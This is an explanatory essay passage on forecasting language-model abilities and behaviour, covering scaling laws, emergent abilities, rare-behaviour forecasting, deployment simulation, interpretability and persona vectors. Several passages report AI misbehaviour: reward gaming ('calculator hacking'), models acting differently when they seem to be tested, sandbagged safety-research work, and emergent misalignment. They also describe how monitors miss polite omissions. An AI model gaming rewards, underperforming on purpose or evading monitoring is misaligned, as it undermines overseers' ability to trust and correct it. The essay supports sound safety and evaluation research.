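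Chance helps decide which earlier programs the language model is given and which tokens it generates. Chance alone could not find programs that work, because there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of just 100 characters drawn from 50 symbols, far too many to search randomly or systematically. The language model makes the search feasible by proposing changes that have some prospect of working, and the checker determines which ones do.

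Such a system still needs a way to avoid repeating itself, because a greedy model with an unchanged prompt would repeat a failed proposal. Random sampling solves this, but so could changing the prompt, either by adding the failed attempt or by working through the stored programs in order. Only an experiment could show whether these methods would find as much as random sampling.

Miranskyy, Sorrenti and Thakar (2024) did that experiment on the starting weights of a network. In *On Using Quasirandom Sequences in Machine Learning for Model Weight Initialization*, they replaced the usual pseudorandom numbers with Sobol' sequences, which are fixed lists designed to fill a space evenly rather than to look random. In one dimension, such a list might start with 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, and then the odd eighths.

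In 60 percent of 120 comparisons, the networks that started from Sobol' sequences either reached a higher accuracy or reached the same accuracy sooner. The networks were small and deliberately simple, and other parts of training still used pseudorandom numbers. The researchers also picked a good starting point for each sequence, although they counted this as four extra passes through the data. Even so, nothing in the results suggests that starting weights need to look random, as long as they differ from one another in a suitable way.

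Regularity can do harm when it is of the wrong kind. Antunes (2025) compared seven generators, with 30 runs for each, and included one that statisticians have long known to be bad. It multiplies the last number by 65,539 and keeps the remainder after division by 2³¹. Because 65,539 is 2¹⁶ + 3, its square leaves the same remainder as 6 × 65,539 − 9, and so

xₙ₊₂ = 6xₙ₊₁ − 9xₙ (mod 2³¹)

Any two consecutive numbers therefore determine the next one. A network trained with this generator to recognise handwritten digits reached 94.4 percent accuracy, compared with about 97.5 percent for the good generators, though a second version of the program showed no clear difference. The effect was largest in reinforcement learning, which fits the direct role that chance plays there. On a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 500, the bad generator averaged 9 points and the best four averaged between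 285 and 328. Two generators of the same type as the bad one, but with better constants, scored only about 72.

### Quantum numbers and ordinary ones

The best generators in that comparison all used fixed rules. If genuine randomness added something that no rule could supply, networks trained with numbers from a physical source should turn out differently, and a few studies have tested whether they do.

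Bird, Ekárt and Faria (2019) compared pseudorandom numbers with random numbers from a quantum processor in *On the Effects of Pseudo and Quantum Random Number Generators in Soft Computing*. They used the numbers for the starting weights of neural networks and for the splits in decision trees, training 25 networks or 100 trees with each source.

| Task | Type of model | Quantum accuracy minus pseudorandom accuracy (points) |
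|---|---|---|
| Recognising accents | Neural network | +0.1 |
| Classifying brain waves | Neural network | +2.82 |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | +0.02 |
| Small colour photographs | Neural network | +0.92 |
| Recognising accents | Decision tree | −0.12 |
| Classifying brain waves | Decision tree | −0.28 |

Bird and colleagues called the differences inexplicable and thought they probably depended on the data. Most are small enough to be due to chance. A reliable difference would be remarkable, because a good pseudorandom generator should pass any feasible test for randomness, and training a network would be a test it failed.

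In *On the effects of biased quantum random numbers on the initialization*, Heese, Wolter and colleagues (2021) looked for the effect with different networks and did not find it. They thought the earlier result might have come from faults in the quantum hardware. The quantum computer they used produced zeros 51.1 percent of the time, and its output failed 144 of 162 statistical checks. They compared it with a quantum source without these faults, an ordinary pseudorandom generator, and a pseudorandom generator biased to match the faulty hardware. After 31 training runs with each source on each of three tasks, they found no statistically significant differences. They expect that any benefit from biased quantum numbers would come from the bias, which a pseudorandom generator can copy.

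Antunes mentions another study, of dropout, in which physical random numbers improved results on some datasets and worsened them on others. All these studies used small networks, and none trained a large language model. Physical random numbers would also be awkward to use at that scale. Antunes points out that they are slow to generate, and that a single large scientific simulation can need a trillion random numbers, too many to store for a repeat run.

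Heese and colleagues collected about 300 million bits from the quantum computer in a little over an hour, stored them in a file, and later read them in order. By the time training began, the quantum numbers were as fixed as the table of random numbers that Ashby used for his homeostat, and anyone with the file could have worked out every starting weight in advance.

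## Whether new abilities can be forecast by evaluation

A developer who cannot calculate what a training run will produce may still be able to forecast it. Insurers don't know which houses will burn down next year, but they can predict the number of fires well enough to set premiums. If developers could forecast models' abilities in a similar way, their surprises would come from poor measurement, and better tests would end them, whether or not training involved chance.

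How well evaluations can forecast a future model's behavior depends largely on what researchers want to predict. This might be its average error on ordinary text, its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), whether it will answer one particular question correctly, or whether it will behave in a way nobody has thought to test for.

### Average error

The average error, or loss, is the average surprisal of the tokens in text that the model has not seen. It falls along a smooth curve as developers use larger models and more data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use a common formula for this curve, which researchers call a scaling law:

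L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. Researchers train small models and choose the other five numbers to fit the results. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If a is 0.3, the term A/Nᵃ halves each time N rises tenfold.

Such curves have held over a more than ten-million-fold range, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains that companies value these curves because they can estimate the cost of a given improvement in loss before paying for the training run, which makes a very large investment less risky.

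Developers can therefore accurately forecast the loss of a model that does not exist yet. But the loss is an average over everything in the text, from spelling to chemistry, so a small improvement could come from almost anywhere. Ganguli and colleagues compared specific abilities to daily weather, which is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Their main example was three-digit addition by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8 percent and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80 percent.

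Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test called Word in Context, for example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without the major changes they had suggested, so they had misjudged what a larger model of the same general kind could do.

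### Ten tokens in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps come mainly from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

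| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right. Raising a model's probability of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts its score from about 0.1 to 11 percent. A further rise to 0.95 is half as large but lifts the score to 60 percent, while the surprisal of each correct token falls from 0.32 to 0.07 bits. A researcher who plotted only the score would see the ability appear suddenly, even though a count of wrong tokens would show steady progress.

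Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on the GPT-3 family with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted the corrections each answer needed, instead of marking it right or wrong, the jumps became smooth curves. They also wrote many more test questions, because a short test can miss a weak ability. A model that gets one sum in 1,000 right, for example, will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. On the longer tests, even the smallest model did better than chance.

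The researchers then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks that had supplied many of the claimed cases. More than 92 percent of its emergent abilities appeared under two ways of marking, both all-or-nothing. One required the output to match the target exactly, and the other required the correct option to be the one the model rated most probable. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. Finally, they used strict marking to produce jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any.

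If this explanation is complete, models never gained abilities suddenly, and people were surprised because their measures were too coarse to show gradual improvement. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that bigger models do perform better but that nothing suggested the whole was "greater than the sum of its parts".

Wei and colleagues had already accepted part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved in small models whose scores were still no better than chance. But they thought strict marking was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get wrong. They also could not tell from the improving loss at what model size the score would jump.

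*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, questions the formula that the BIG-Bench analysis used to measure emergence. The formula divides the total rise in score by a typical step between one model size and the next. In the survey's example, four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5. That is too low to count as emergent, though most people would call the rise from 20 to 90 percent a jump.

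Some jumps also appear under smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models on two large multiple-choice exams, one of them MMLU. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer began to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level. Zhao and colleagues still found their two clusters of models across random seeds when they measured surprisal. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) used continuous measurements inside the model, as Schaeffer advised, and still found abrupt changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

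The word "emergence" makes the dispute harder to follow. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) point out in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that scientists do not normally require emergence to be sudden. A fluid has emergent properties because a few quantities, such as pressure, predict its behaviour without tracking its molecules. By that standard, the small network that learned to add using rotations around a circle is a better example of emergence than a jump in a benchmark score, because a short description of those rotations predicts what the network does.

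Schaeffer's argument is strongest for tasks like arithmetic, where the required answer is known and each token can earn partial credit. The jump still matters to anyone who uses the model, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. But a developer could have predicted it by measuring the per-token accuracy p in small models, extrapolating it to the large one, and raising it to the tenth power for a ten-token answer. For other tasks, the developer would have to find a smoothly rising measurement before the large model exists, which is much harder than finding one afterwards.

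### From loss to a benchmark score

Scores on multiple-choice tests are not easy to forecast, even though each answer is a single choice among a few options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It chooses correctly if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them has the remaining 0.6. To forecast the score, a developer therefore has to predict the probability the model will give each wrong answer as well as the right one.

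The study examined individual questions at each stage of scoring, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For a set of school science questions, it measured how closely each question's score correlated with the computation used in training. When the score was the probability of the correct answer alone, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. That share fell to about 40 percent when the score compared this probability with those of the wrong options, and it fell further when answers were marked only as right or wrong.

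The Brier score had removed LaMDA's jumps in the earlier paper, but it did not help here because it still depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. A smooth curve is therefore not always predictable. The errors also do not cancel out over many questions, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another can change the score on one question without an opposite change on others.

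*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) plotted benchmark scores against loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 tasks (39 percent) improved along a smooth, predictable line. On the others, scores jumped, fell as models improved, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or were too noisy to read.

The trends also depended on details that seem unimportant. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text looked better or worse than models trained on another, depending on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one project's experiments but followed a clean line in another's, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. All the data came from two projects, so the figure of 39 percent may not hold elsewhere. The researchers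 think better techniques may overcome these difficulties, as they did for training neural networks, which used to be notoriously hard.

Some of the difficulty in forecasting comes from the small models used to make the forecast. In their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws for loss to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They found that models this small follow a scaling law if the training settings, such as the step size, are tuned carefully enough, though many researchers had concluded that they do not. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they could not detect a law. With 64 they found a rough one, and with 256 it was accurate.

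Small models need this care because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore find at least one such combination 28 percent of the time for the smaller model and 73 percent for the larger. Repeated tries with small models take little compute, since a single run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

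Forecasting much further ahead was less successful. When the researchers fitted the law to several separate sets of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mostly because the estimates of E differed. This affected the choice of whether to place a network's normalization layers (which keep its internal numbers in a suitable range) before or after the main calculations. Placing them after seemed to do better eventually, at sizes beyond those tested, if each design had its own E, but placing them before stayed ahead if both designs shared one E. Lourie and colleagues preferred to place them before, partly because that design did better at the sizes where the law was most reliable.

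Developers could choose between model designs without predicting any abilities, because models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if their training data are the same. The better design is the one that reaches a given loss with less compute. When the training data differ, models with the same loss can have different abilities, so a developer who improves both the model and its data from one generation to the next cannot rely on loss to compare the generations' abilities.

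### Expert forecasts and the speed of change

People can also forecast scores by judgement, taking account of money, competition and new methods, which no curve includes. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions, whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. According to the institute's 2025 review, the superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance and the AI experts 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, a surprisal of 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the AI experts.

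Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the actual outcomes, and the experts 24.6 percent. Four questions are a small sample, and these are related, so one period of fast progress could make the forecasts on all of them wrong. But both groups underestimated progress, and the experts' knowledge of the field helped only somewhat.

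Progress on paid work has been faster still. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

A forecaster in October 2025 had very little to extrapolate from. A score of 2.5 percent means one project in forty, and each project is marked pass or fail, so an agent that nearly finished every project would have scored about the same as one that could not start any. Accuracy also depended on the choice of model. Anthropic's table gave about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but a forecast that was right about one leading model in November 2026 could have been wrong by a factor of two about another.

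### Whether a model will get one question right

Even a correct forecast of a model's average score is little help in predicting how it will do on individual questions. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on a set of problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Someone who knows only that figure has to assign the same chance of success to the easiest problem and the hardest.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to do better by measuring what each question demands. They wrote instructions for rating questions from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales, which cover areas of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and features such as how unusual the question is. A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B" and "no C are D" might get 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other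 people's minds. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well with a sample of human ratings.

The researchers ran 15 language models on the questions. For each model, they trained a simple predictor that uses a question's ratings, and a number for how hard its answer is to guess, to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. Roughly, a model with an ability of 2 on some scale will probably fail a question that requires 4.

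They judged the predictors by AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor gave a higher probability of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Using the model's average score as the prediction for every question gives an AUROC of 0.5, because it treats all questions alike. The table also shows two predictors that used the text of the question instead of the ratings.

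| Questions to predict | Ratings of demands | Fine-tuned language model | Averaged word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, predictions from the ratings were no better than those of a language model given the questions. They were clearly better on new benchmarks, where the predictor based on word meanings fell below chance. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing on average by about 1 percentage point for familiar tasks and 4 points for new benchmarks.

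Some models were harder to predict than others. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for o1, an early reasoning model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to their collection having few questions that were too hard for the best models. That problem will have grown, because today's models are far stronger than any of the 15.

*Nature* has since published the work. Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, says in its article *ADeLe* that the method predicts success on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered 71 percent of the questions correctly in the 2025 version, so always predicting success would have been 71 percent accurate.

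The method requires a model that has already answered thousands of questions, so it cannot predict what next year's model will do. It also predicts only whether an answer will be right, which is at most 1 bit of information on average, while a 1,000-token answer might carry 1,000 bits of surprise.

### How often something rare will happen

Developers concerned about harmful behaviour often care less about a model's typical answer than about the worst answer in a billion. A test of 1,000 questions will usually miss behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) found a way to forecast such behaviour before anyone sees it.

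A model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time still gives some small probability to complying. The researchers could calculate the probability of a specified harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the model to produce it. They did this for many differently worded requests and took the highest probability. As the number of requests grows, that probability rises in a regular way, with the answer's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) falling as a power of the number of requests.

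Here is an invented example in which the surprisal halves with every tenfold increase.

| Number of requests | Surprisal of the harmful answer to the worst request | Chance of that answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.6 bits | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 13.3 bits | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.6 bits | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 3.3 bits | 1 in 10 |

A developer who had tested 1,000 requests would know the values in the first two rows and would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer. The last two rows are forecasts. In practice, Jones and colleagues made such forecasts by fitting a line to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extending it.

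They tried this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Anthropic models. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth, as were 72 percent of their forecasts for the single worst request. The average error for the worst request was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

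An estimate that is off by a factor of ten can be enough for a developer to judge whether to expect a failure in the first week or not at all. The method mainly requires test requests that resemble the ones people will send later. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that it needs access to the range of inputs the model will receive after release. Attackers who learn from failed attempts would change that range.

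These failures depend on chance more directly than most of the surprises described so far. Under greedy decoding, a model would never give an answer whose first token had a probability of 1 in 10,000, but sampling will eventually draw such a token. Because the draws are random, their probabilities give a fair idea of how many conversations will go wrong, though not which ones.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested a more direct method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write it. Another model checked whether the new model misbehaved in any of 20 ways, such as producing forbidden content or deceiving the user about which tools it had used. The share of bad replies was the forecast of how often the new model would misbehave after release.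 Using real conversations also helps because they look less like a test, and models can behave differently when a conversation looks like one.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases in the GPT-5 series. The method correctly predicted whether a kind of forbidden content would become more or less frequent 92 percent of the time, counting only kinds whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct 54 percent of the time, about the same as chance. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

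Predicting that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model worked nearly as well for one of the releases, GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues' method came closer than this much simpler rule for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average error was no lower. Its advantage was among the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where it came closer for eight. Those changes would have surprised a designer who expected the rates to stay the same.

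The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools responded. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

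### Behaviour that nobody thought to test

All of these methods need someone to specify the behaviour first. Jones and colleagues chose the harmful answers, Zhou and colleagues knew the correct ones, and a benchmark contains only the questions its makers thought of. Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that whole areas of a model's competence may stay unknown until someone happens to give it the right input. They mentioned AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found ways to make it discuss any subject they liked. The developers had in effect released all of GPT-3's abilities with the game.

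Simulated conversations can help here because the developer does not have to invent the situations. Williams and colleagues also had an automatic system search the simulated replies for kinds of misbehaviour that were not on their list. They report that this search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. That is encouraging, but they ran the check after people knew about the behaviour, which makes it easier to find.

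The search reduces an open-ended problem to two smaller ones: collecting enough conversations and recognising bad behaviour in them. The number of conversations needed can be calculated. If a behaviour occurs in 3 of every 100,000 replies, a random sample of 100,000 replies has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one case. No such calculation exists for recognition. A reader who sees working code will not notice that the model could have written better code, and a monitor that looks for forbidden content will miss a polite reply that doesn't mention a failed step.

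The sample also has to include the situation in which the behaviour occurs. The main forecasts left out business customers, programmers who connect to the model through their own software, and conversations with attached files. They also reused people's conversations with an older model, and people may ask a more capable model for different things.

Most tests designed in advance would have missed emergent misalignment, since nobody who fine-tuned a model on insecure code had a reason to ask it about dictators. GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research is even harder to detect, because each piece of work could be mistaken for an honest failure. OpenAI measured the gap with matched tasks, but only someone who already suspects that a task's stated purpose affects the quality of the work would think to make that comparison.

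## How far reading a model's internals makes it predictable

Behavior that nobody thought to test for must still come from the model's parameters, which the developer has in full. Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from those parameters and the numbers it computes as it runs. If this research fully succeeded, a developer could look for surprising behavior without first guessing what to test for.

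Someone who has a model's parameters may still have to run it to learn what it will do, and by then it is too late to predict the output. A useful account of the model's internals therefore has to provide information that running the model does not.

Reading a model's internals might explain an answer the researcher already has, in which case they can search for whatever led to it. Or it might predict something before it happens, such as a later word, a wrong answer or the effect of a training run. Predicting is harder because a prediction can fail.

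### Directions, patches and steering

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space these numbers define. The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to run the model on texts that show the concept and on texts that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other.

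In an invented example with only two activations per reply, flattering replies average (3, 1) and frank ones average (1, 2). The direction for flattery is the difference, (2, −1). Multiplying a new reply's activations by these numbers and adding the results gives its score. A reply with activations (4, 1) scores 7 and one with (1, 3) scores −1, so the first looks more flattering.

Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from the activations. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, warns that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The model may not use it, and a powerful probe may have memorised the labels or computed the property on its own.

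Single units are hard to interpret because one often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a much longer list. Many features match something a person can name.

Researchers find out which parts of a model matter by interfering with them. In activation patching, they save one part's activations during one run and paste them into another. Suppose a model says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the Colosseum is in Rome. If pasting one part's activations from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes the answer to Paris, that part helps determine the city. Baherwani and colleagues used a version of this test when they copied attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint. Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations. If their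 account is right, the model's behaviour should change as they predict.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) combined these methods in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, arrived at particular answers. They first trained a more readable substitute, with 30 million features, for part of the model. The substitute is inexact, so for each prompt they added correction terms that nobody can interpret. They also took the model's attention patterns as given, without explaining them.

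The researchers then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, dropped the weak links, and grouped related features by hand. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about the real model, and they tested it by suppressing or swapping features in that model.

For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram linked Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered Sacramento.

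In their best-known case, the researchers gave Claude a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and Claude, using greedy decoding, wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, which suggests that it planned the rhyme in advance instead of looking for one only at the end. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". The same kind of intervention at other tokens did not change the last word.

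The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word in 70 percent of cases. So someone reading the features at the line break could sometimes make a good guess at a word several tokens ahead. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their substitute model lacked the right features or because Claude did not always plan.

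The study's arithmetic example shows why asking a model how it works is no substitute for looking. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one route that put the sum at roughly 92 and another that worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues think that it learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and learned to add by a separate process. (The small network that added by turning a circle used a different method again.)

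The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in text that wasn't arithmetic. In one case, Claude had to supply the year for a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. Testing Claude on ordinary sums would have given no reason to suspect that the same features help it date references.

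Lindsey and colleagues report gaining satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these explain only a small fraction of what the model does. The study is much better evidence that researchers can explain some outputs afterwards than that they can predict outputs in general.

### Predicting a change of character before training

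Also in 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which a developer can use before training a model on new data. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers prompt a model to be evil, for example, and then to be harmless, and collect its replies to the same questions under each prompt. Asked about a lost wallet full of cash, the evil version might advise keeping the money. A second model removes replies that are incoherent or do not show the intended character. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of replies. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the process needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language.

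To screen training data, a developer runs the examples through the model and measures how far the resulting activations lie along the vector. Training on examples that score high for evil is likely to make the model more evil, so the developer can remove them beforehand. The pattern Nadaf blocked to prevent emergent misalignment was a similar direction, which separated reckless speakers from cautious ones.

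Later work suggests that these directions are durable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from saved copies of OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion parameters. They could do this after only 0.22 percent of pretraining, and vectors from early copies still steered the finished model. But the vectors did change, and the earliest had a similarity of only about 0.3 to those at the end of pretraining, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The vector for evil reached full strength early, while the one for humour barely worked even at the end.

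*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard method could not extract directions for some traits, although using a vector from a related fine-tuned model could recover one of them. The paper leaves open whether a map of one model's traits would apply to another model, or to the same model after fine-tuning.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder kind of prediction, using training sets that make a model favour pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City, although the examples seem unrelated to these targets. Before training the model on this data, they averaged its activations over the examples. They then added a multiple of this average to its activations while it answered questions such as "What is your favourite animal?", and counted how often it named the target. Finally, they trained Qwen3-14B on the data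 to test the prediction.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

A keyword search and a language model that read the data both failed to detect any of the four preferences. The new method predicted the direction correctly for three of them, and for pandas it took 449 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 for training. It got the direction wrong for New York because even ordinary training data nearly wiped out the model's preference for that city. The Reagan forecast had the right direction, but a developer who trusted it would still have been badly surprised by the result.

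Calling these figures predictions is also questionable, because the researchers tried a range of multiples and reported the best result. A developer who had not yet trained the model would not know which multiple to choose. The method still has some value without that choice, since with the multiple fixed at 1 it forecast a rise for Reagan, to between 15 and 19 percent.

Researchers should also compare any method that reads activations with observing how other models behave. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* trained three models towards each of 24 traits, one at a time, and measured how the other traits shifted. Training for cooperation, for example, made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests.

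The best forecast for one model used the results of the same training on the other two and had a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would mean a perfect ordering). Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35, and the models' forecasts about themselves reached 0.24. As Lindsey and colleagues found with addition, a model's description of itself was a poor guide to its behaviour. No method was accurate enough to rely on, and each training run used only one seed.

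*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* had more success with a narrower problem. If a model learns to give unsafe medical advice, how often will it give unsafe advice about home repairs? Across five models, the two rates roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained field)

where Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. For unsafe advice, the line typically accounted for 67 percent of the variation in the fifth model's rates, and for flattery 94 percent. These forecasts need no understanding of what happens inside.

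But the forecast depends on which layers are trained. β for medical advice and home repairs was 0.63 when the researchers changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when they changed only the last three. If both lines give a rate of 16 percent elsewhere when the medical rate is 50 percent, then raising the medical rate to 84 percent raises the rate elsewhere to 36 percent on the first line and 26 percent on the second. Steering individual layers did not reproduce this pattern, so the directions researchers can find do not yet explain it.

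### Predicting which answers are wrong

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's internals to predict whether its answer to an unfamiliar question is right. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. A sound method compares the price with each limit and gives the answer yes only if the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one. The researchers searched the activations of Llama 3 8B for directions that encode the results of these comparisons. They tested a candidate direction by copying its value from the model's run on one question into its run on another and checking whether the answer changed as the method requires.

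To judge a new answer, the researchers copied the same part of the activations from the model's run on that question into runs on other questions it had answered correctly. If those runs then gave the answer the account predicts, the model had probably used its usual method on the new question, so the researchers predicted that its answer was right.

They compared this causal check with two simpler predictors. One was the model's confidence (the probability it gave to its own answer). The other was a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the question's last token. They then changed details that should not matter, such as the currency. The table gives AUROC scores, where 0.5 is guessing, and for confidence it shows the best of several versions.

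| Task and change | Causal check | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, different currency format | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Working out which person receives something, names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Exam questions with distracting text | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Following an instruction, greater length | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

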